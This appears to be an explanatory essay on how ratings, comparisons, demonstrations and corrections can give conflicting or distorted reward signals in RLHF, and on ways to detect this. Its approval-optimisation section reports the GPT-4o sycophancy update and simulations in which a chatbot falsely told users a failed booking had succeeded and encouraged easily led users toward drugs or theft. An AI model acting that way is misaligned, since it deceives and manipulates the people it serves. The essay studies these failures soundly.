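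People's feedback also depends on how capable they believe the system is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one.

In their simplified version, the safe action earns 0, while the risky one leads to a second decision that earns +10 if the system gets it right and −10 if it doesn't. An annotator who expects the system to succeed 80% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and prefers it. If the trained system succeeds only 30% of the time, the action is worth −4. Her feedback then trains the system to take a bad risk, even though her values and reasoning are fine.

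Dandekar and colleagues prove that if an annotator's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 leads to a loss of at most 10. The proof assumes that the annotator compares single steps and makes no random errors. In a study with people, the researchers used priming to change participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities, and this significantly changed the participants' comparisons.

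### When pooling helps

If each kind of feedback has its own distortion, pooling several kinds should dilute them all. Suppose each learned reward is r plus an m of equal size, and the developer averages them before picking the best of 64 replies. The gain in latent reward depends on whether the distortions are related:

| Kinds of feedback pooled | Distortions unrelated | Distortions correlate at 0.5 |
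|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 1.84 |
| Unlimited | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Combining different kinds of feedback cancels out only the distortions they don't share. In the right-hand column, where the distortions are shared, even an unlimited number of kinds does no better than two kinds with unrelated distortions. The slippery ground causes a shared distortion, and so does a confident tone that misleads annotators both when they rate and when they compare.

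Developers who pool feedback usually multiply probabilities instead of averaging rewards, so a kind of feedback has more influence when there is more of it. Suppose 900 comparisons imply a weight of −0.5 on warmth, 100 demonstrations imply a weight of 1, and every piece carries the same amount of information. The pooled weight is roughly 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.35. Adding 9,000 more comparisons moves it to about −0.49. If the demonstrations were right, the extra comparisons make the estimate less accurate and the system more certain of it.

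Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe what goes wrong when sources of reward information contradict each other. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better and keep giving in. A system that trusts both her words and her behavior can't find a reward that explains both well, so it gives every candidate a very low probability. Rescaling those probabilities to add up to 1 can then produce a confident but meaningless answer.

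Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend becoming less certain when sources conflict. In another of their examples, Alice says that she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Her words imply a weight of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour, while her past bookings imply −9 on each dollar and −1 on each hour. Averaging the weights would lead an assistant to book the $2 flight, which is not the best choice under either set. An assistant that kept the whole range of trade-offs open would treat any of the four flights as possibly right, and could ask her. The drawback is that a very uncertain system has less information to guide its actions, and they note that every method they compared has to trade caution against usefulness.

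### A worked case: MAVRL

MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, fits one reward to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. In the gridworlds, it uses 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. The training objective, as the paper prints it, averages within each kind of feedback before adding the kinds together. This would give the one demonstration as much weight as all 256 stops, although the researchers say that the data and the models of the annotators determine how much each kind counts, with no weights set by hand.

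With these amounts, the four kinds together matched or beat the best single kind in all three gridworlds. Part of the benefit came from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total at 64 pieces, the combination scored 53 in one gridworld and 46 in another, while comparisons alone scored 70 and 75. On this scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is nearly optimal. In the third gridworld, the combination tied with ratings alone.

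They also corrupted the feedback, one kind at a time. The table shows scores in two of the gridworlds, where the combination scored 100 before any corruption:

| Corrupted kind | Cliff world: that kind alone | Cliff world: all four kinds | Sparse world: that kind alone | Sparse world: all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 15 | 38 | 10 | 50 |
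| Ratings | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 29 | 100 | 20 | 90 |

When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, the other kinds of feedback made up for it, but they did not make up for a corrupted demonstration. Corrupting all four kinds at once did about as much damage as corrupting the demonstration alone. The demonstration was the scarcest kind of feedback but did the most harm, probably because the system assumed a reliability (β) of 10 for a demonstrator whose true β was 0.1. Overestimating β makes a system treat mistakes as strong evidence, so the influence of each kind of feedback depends on its assumed reliability as well as its quantity.

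None of these tests includes kinds of feedback that conflict systematically, because no kind reliably favoured something that the reward did not. The corrupted comparisons were close to coin tosses, and the ratings had random noise added. The stops came nearest to a consistent bias, because the simulated supervisor intervened much less readily than the system assumed, but she was still responding to the same reward. All the feedback was simulated, and Baur and colleagues leave human feedback, with its possible systematic biases, to future work. Their results support pooling noisy kinds of feedback, but do not show what happens when people favour warmth in their ratings and remove it in their corrections.

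### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added a new kind of feedback when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and had to start withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believes the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

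Changing the weights of two feedback signals can make training encourage a behavior it used to discourage. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for each unit of flattery and the thumbs signal adds 2. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, each unit of flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, so training discourages it. At 40%, each unit raises the reward by 0.2 points, so training encourages flattery even though the primary signal still penalizes it and has most of the weight.

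OpenAI's account, which the company presents as an early assessment, doesn't establish that the thumbs data caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself. It published no weights and no results from a model trained without the thumbs signal. The account also doesn't show that users' ratings misrepresented their values. Some users may have sincerely preferred the flattering replies, while others may have liked each reply but disliked where the conversations led. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, is closer to the second explanation, since it says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

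OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The company had tried the model on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which could share the bias of the new training signal. Bansal and colleagues had similarly found that models did better when tested with the same kind of feedback that trained them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to let such concerns block a release and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

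### Experiments on optimising for approval

In May 2025, a few weeks after the GPT-4o update, Meta published an experiment that isolates what OpenAI's account can't. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted "Love" reactions, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. All three versions also trained on rewards for helpfulness and safety, which Meta had learned from annotators' comparisons. The researchers then randomly assigned real users to the three versions:

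| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Effect on the other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small fall in helpfulness, fall in safety |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger fall in helpfulness, similar fall in safety |

(The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.)

The most visible change was a bubblier tone. Under heavy optimisation, the model also began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of replies, often to close a conversation warmly, so the reward model had learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. This meets all the conditions for harm because the effect is systematic, the model can say goodbye at any point, and the optimisation was strong enough to exploit the association. The reward model also gave some appropriate refusals lower scores, because users seldom leave hearts on them.

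Users gave the hearts and paid experts made the comparisons, so the conflict between the two doesn't prove that one person values different things under the two methods. Han and colleagues also found that new users who gave hearts more often were more likely to still be active in their second week, which is some evidence that hearts measure something worthwhile. But they recommend using hearts only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because hearts alone mostly capture a positive tone.

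Simulations show that the result can be much worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. As in the slippery ground example, the rating reflects a false belief about the world, but here the system being trained created that belief.

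In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft. Only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and the background text hinted at which users were easily led. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. A distortion that barely shows in the average can therefore still do serious harm if the system can tell whose feedback contains it. Adding safety data during training did little to reduce the behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations with an AI judge worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

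The simulated users were built to be exploitable, so these results show what training can do with such feedback, but not how often real people give it. Evidence from real evaluators is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human approval made models better at misleading people about facts and code. A later review, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, attributes much of that finding to major bugs in the training set-up. When the reviewers fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

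## How the distortion could be detected

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update only after users had started using it. To find a distortion before training, a researcher has to ask the same people for their preferences in different ways and check whether a single reward function can explain all the answers.

### A study with all four kinds of feedback

Suppose a researcher recruits people to give feedback on answers to health questions. The study could run as follows:

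1. The researcher writes a reply to each question in the same four versions as in the test for halo effects (accurate or false, warm or impersonal).
2. Each person does four tasks on the same questions: rating single replies, comparing pairs, writing replies and correcting drafts.
3. Each task has its own session, about a week after the last one, and the order of the tasks is random.
4. Everyone then does all four tasks again, with some of the same items.
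5. The researcher sets aside part of each kind of feedback, learns rewards from the rest, and tests them on the part set aside.

| Feature of the study | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same people do every task | Different people want different things |
| The same questions appear in every task | Some topics call for more warmth than others |
| Separate sessions | People copy their last answer, or one misreading affects two tasks |
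| Random order | Practice or fatigue always affects the same task |
| Repeated items | The disagreement is only random error |
| Accuracy and warmth vary independently | One value stands in for the other |

Four orders are enough for every task to come once in each position and once directly after each of the others.

Existing datasets rarely allow these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used datasets, the same person seldom judges the same output twice. They also point out that repetition can't reveal differences in how people interpret a word. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will give very consistent answers. The researcher should therefore also interview some participants about how they understood the instructions, especially if the wording differs between tasks.

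Demonstrations are the hardest part of the design. Ratings and comparisons can cover the same replies, but a demonstration, as Metz and colleagues define it, isn't a response to any particular behaviour. The researcher controls the question but not how accurate or warm the participant's reply is, and doesn't know what else the participant could have written. One remedy is to ask each participant, at the end of the study, to write one reply as warmly as possible and another as accurately as possible. If a participant's warmest attempt is still cold, her cold demonstrations are poor evidence that she dislikes warmth.

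People's feedback also depends on what they see beforehand. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 people gave a robot arm 216 demonstrations, either unguided, with a sample of the robot's behaviour, or with an explanation, and the demonstrations differed between these conditions. In the health study, participants who have already compared polished replies might imitate them when writing their own, which is another reason to randomise the order of the tasks.

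Corrections start from a draft, so the researcher can at least control what people correct. To check for anchoring, the researcher can give a random half of the people the warm version of a reply and the other half the impersonal version.

*RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes software for collecting several kinds of feedback, says that demonstrations with robots generally need an interface built for the particular environment. Researchers also have to decide who gives each kind of feedback, and when. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), some participants found that the robot was still far from the intended task after two demonstrations, so they kept demonstrating instead of correcting it. If people choose which kind of feedback to give, they will mostly correct behaviour that was nearly right and give demonstrations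 for the rest.

### The closest existing studies

Nobody appears to have published a study in which the same people gave all four kinds of feedback on the same tasks. The robot study just described collected three kinds from people in person, but it tested a learning algorithm, not whether the three kinds agreed.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, all seven participants gave their demonstrations before their comparisons, so practice could have improved the comparisons. They were also following a reward shown on the screen, not their own values.

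*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used people's own preferences. Ten people answered 20 plain comparisons about driving and 20 that also asked about particular features. The researchers learned one reward from each set. They had no true reward to check these against, so they asked each participant to choose between the driving that the two rewards recommended in ten new situations. This is a sensible way to settle a conflict between two types of comparison. In a study of all four kinds of feedback, however, the final choice could favour the reward learned from comparisons simply because the choice is itself a comparison.

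### Predicting one kind of feedback from another

A cross-prediction test doesn't require finding the true reward. The researcher learns a reward from only one kind of feedback, uses it to predict another kind, and compares the accuracy of those predictions with the highest accuracy possible.

That ceiling depends on how reliable the feedback is. Suppose an annotator repeats some comparisons weeks later and makes the same choice 82% of the time. If she picks the reply she favours with probability q in every pair, two choices match with probability

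q² + (1 − q)²

which is 0.82 when q is 0.9. A perfect prediction of her favourite would then be right 90% of the time. But she might instead be certain about 64% of the pairs and toss a coin for the other 36%. Her choices would still match 82% of the time, and in that case no prediction could be right more than 82% of the time. The ceiling therefore lies somewhere between 82% and 90%.

Suppose the researcher tests three rewards on 200 of her comparisons. In half of the pairs, one reply is both more accurate and warmer. In the other half, one reply is more accurate and the other is warmer.

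| Reward learned from | One reply better on both | Accuracy against warmth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her comparisons in another session | 94% | 78% | 86% |
| Her ratings | 93% | 75% | 84% |
| Her demonstrations | 92% | 48% | 70% |

The ratings predict her comparisons about as well as other comparisons do, so there is no sign that she weighs the two values differently when she rates. The demonstrations predict her choices well on the easy pairs but no better than chance on the trade-offs. With 100 trade-off pairs, a gap of 30 points is far too large to be sampling error. The overall figure of 70% would not have shown where the problem was, and with mostly easy pairs the problem might not have shown up at all.

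Her demonstrations might still come from the same reward as her comparisons, since a few written replies may contain too little information about trade-offs. To check, the researcher can simulate demonstrations from the reward learned from her comparisons, then learn a new reward from those. If the new reward predicts the trade-off pairs 72% of the time, a lack of information doesn't explain why the one learned from her real demonstrations predicts only 48%. But the simulation has to assume which replies she could have written (the choice set), so the lower accuracy could still mean that she couldn't write warmly.

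The test should also run in the other direction, from comparisons to demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* gives formulas for the probability of a demonstration, comparison or correction under the same reward, so a researcher can score a reward learned from comparisons by how probable it makes her demonstrations. Correcting an obvious error is a weak test, because almost any sensible reward will predict that she prefers her edited reply to the draft. A researcher would learn more by giving her a draft that is both cold and slightly inaccurate, with time to fix only one fault, and predicting which one she fixes.

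The cross-prediction test complements the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which checks whether feedback separates accuracy from warmth, and the likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether two sets of weights are proportional. The cross-prediction test doesn't require the weights, so it also works with neural reward models.

### Feedback that no reward explains

Developers who can't run a new study can look for warning signs in the feedback they already have. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the rationality coefficient, β, as an alarm. Their robot estimates β together with the weights on the features it knows about. If some set of weights explains the feedback, a high β fits best. If none does, the person looks almost random whichever weights the robot tries, and the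 best β is low. (They fix the overall size of the weights so that values of β can be compared.)

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The three features in the robot's model were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

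The alarm failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Something close to a false alarm also occurred when people tried to keep the cup near the table. They lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it to table height at once. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together indicated the right feature.

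For corrections, the robot judges how efficiently the person pushed:

β = k / (2λ(u² − u*²))

Here u is the strength of her push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which she can push, and λ is how much she dislikes effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and a push of 4 would have been enough. A push of 4.1 then gives a β of about 1.2, and a push of 5 gives 0.11. The lower value suggests that she was trying to change something else. Among 12 other people, β was significantly higher when they corrected a feature the robot knew (p = 0.0017).

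In a third experiment, another 12 people corrected a robot that either estimated β or used a fixed value. When they were correcting a feature missing from its model, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted, mainly because it ignored corrections it couldn't explain. When the model included the feature, the two did equally well.

For human feedback on chatbots, a low β is much more informative when annotators judge some items more than once. If an annotator's answers to a repeated item seldom match, she is probably unreliable. If they match nearly every time and β is still low, the model is missing something that guides her, such as a wish to teach. But a low β can't reveal a distortion that looks like a preference. If a layout makes her choose as if she disliked warmth, and the model includes warmth as a feature, a reward that penalises warmth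 will explain her choices very well, so β won't be low.

### Rewards that contradict each other

That distortion could still show up as a conflict with another kind of feedback. If two learned rewards favour different behaviour, at least one of them is wrong about what the person wants here, but the conflict doesn't show which. Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat such a conflict as a reason to become less certain, and their experiments show more than one way to do so.

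One experiment used a small cooking game in which flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone. One reward gives 3 for cake and nothing for toast, the other gives 3 for toast and nothing for cake, and both give 1 for pasta. A system that assumes one of the two rewards is correct should make dough and then wait, since both cake and toast need it. A system that allows for errors in each individual weight must also allow for the possibility that the person wants neither cake nor toast. It should leave the flour alone, because making dough would rule out pasta. Systems built on these two assumptions behaved as expected.

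Their main method makes the more trusting assumption. It models a person who acts sometimes on one reward and sometimes on the other, then infers which rewards would explain that mixture of behavior. They prove that following any of the inferred rewards is no worse than following the worse of the original two. This guarantee helps little if both original rewards are bad. They also tested the method only in this toy game.

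A developer could use the same idea without the algorithm by training one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then sending annotators back the pairs of replies that the two models rank in opposite orders. Those pairs show where the two kinds of feedback conflict, which a single accuracy score doesn't show.

### Which features a reward model has learned

An audit of a reward model looks for the features that raise or lower its scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, do this with a regression:

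score = prompt effect + sum of the effects of the reply's features + error

They applied it to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the replies for these two intended features and 17 unintended ones, such as eloquence. The researchers then compared a reward model trained on this data with an earlier version that wasn't. In the earlier version, being harmless lowered a reply's score by 0.85 points. In the later one, it raised the score by 2.09. Eloquence still raised the score in the later version, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.40.

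In 26% of pairs, the later reward model gave a higher score to the reply that the annotator had rejected. Some of these disagreements may be due to annotator error. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time where both versions of the reward model disagreed with it, compared with 86% where both agreed. Revel and colleagues also had a model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style without changing the meaning, which lowered the reward model's agreement with the human labels from 74% to 71%. If the preferred reply became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would disagree with the label rose by 13%.

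The regression has two acknowledged weaknesses. Researchers have to list the features in advance, and labelling models sometimes differ on which replies have them. The regression can also credit a feature with the effect of something that merely accompanies it.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve these problems by training a language model to propose reasons why one reply scored higher than another. It tests each reason by adding the feature the reason names to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. The best explainers passed both tests for 38% to 48% of their reasons, compared with 19% to 23% for a method with preset features. About a quarter would have passed if the edits had moved scores up or down at random. More than half of the best explainers' reasons failed at least one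 test, so many plausible explanations of a reward model are still wrong.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, examine feedback data directly, using a neural network to find recurring differences between replies. They separate what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer, which matters when comparing kinds of feedback. If no two replies in the comparison data differ in warmth, for example, those comparisons can't conflict with ratings about warmth. In seven datasets, they found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

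An audit that finds no bias doesn't prove there is none. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that rediscovered known biases towards length and formatting in RewardBench 2, a set of preference tests, without any hints. In one part of the data, none of the program's 95 candidate features was significant. That part may have been free of such biases, or it may have contained some that the program had no way to express.

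Audits also don't show where a bias came from. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence, the style of particular models and the order of answers. Annotators might really like some of these features, the feedback method might have made them stand out, or the reward model might have learned them by accident. To test whether the feedback method caused a bias, a developer could have the same people rate and compare the same replies, train a reward model on each kind of feedback, and run the same audit on both. If warmth raises scores in one model and lowers them in the other, the feedback method is the most likely cause.

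### Tired or distressed annotators

Annotators' preferences might also depend on how they feel while they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under prolonged strain may come to favour replies that validate feelings immediately and leave practical advice for later.

In their model, a fraction f of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by δ, so the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a difference in learned reward of about 0.12. Training can magnify this effect. It multiplies the odds of the validating reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained policy close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

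Adding more annotators wouldn't reveal the distortion if they work under the same conditions. Checking the reward model against new labels from the same people wouldn't either, because those labels would contain the same shift.

All of this is a proposal. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and the evidence that annotators suffer strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little from people who compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, including that annotators' preference for validating replies grows with their exposure to disturbing content. Testing this prediction requires companies' private records.

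They also plan a pilot in which three versions of one open model answer 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. They would measure features such as how early a reply offers validation. They report no results, and say that even a positive result would show only that their measures work, not that annotators' distress had caused anything. A developer with the records could check more directly whether each annotator's choices change over a shift or after a run of distressing prompts.

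### What comparisons between methods miss

Comparing different kinds of feedback cannot reveal a bias that affects them all equally. If people wrongly believe that a floor is slippery, each kind of feedback can predict the others as accurately as possible while the learned reward is still wrong. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the feedback, such as an inspection of the floor or an experiment that changes what people believe. For a value such as warmth, there may be no outside standard to check against.

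A system's good performance doesn't prove that the feedback it was trained on was good. Kharyal and colleagues found that robots trained on people's ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ratings, even though people's ratings contained inconsistencies.

Small studies miss modest effects. With ten participants, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift between two methods only if the shift is about as large as its standard deviation across people. Detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 90 participants. The studies closest to the full design had between seven and 12 participants.

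Asking the same people repeatedly can also change what they want. Ghafouri and colleagues describe preferences as partly "formed by the asking". Someone who has compared warm and accurate replies for an hour may settle on a rule and apply it in every later session, which would make her ratings and comparisons agree more. The first session can be used to check for this, because everyone has done only one task by then. If ratings and comparisons differ more between people in the first session than within people by the end, the study has probably made participants more consistent.

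### What it would cost

Participants in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* received at least $15 for about 45 minutes. At that rate, eight sessions would cost $120 per person, or $10,800 for 90 people. Writing the replies, having doctors check them and replacing people who drop out would add to the cost. Specialist annotators would cost much more.

A developer who already collects comparisons could start with a smaller test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. At minimum, the developer could take 500 pairs of replies that force a choice between accuracy and warmth, and have the same annotators compare each pair twice and rate both replies twice, on different days. A fine rating scale would keep ties rare.

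Suppose the repeated comparisons match 75% of the time, and the winners implied by the repeated ratings match 68% of the time. If both methods follow the same preference and find the same pairs difficult, a rating and a comparison should pick the same winner with probability

½ + ½ · √((2 × 0.75 − 1) × (2 × 0.68 − 1)) = 0.71

If they actually agree on 61% of the pairs, the gap is nearly four standard errors, and random error is unlikely to explain it. A gap of three points would be too small to detect. The standard errors would be larger if a few annotators supplied most of the answers.

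This version leaves out demonstrations and corrections, where differences in skill and effort make disagreement more likely. To include some of each, the developer could have the annotators write replies to ten of the questions and edit drafts for ten others, then add those texts, unlabelled, to a later round of comparisons.
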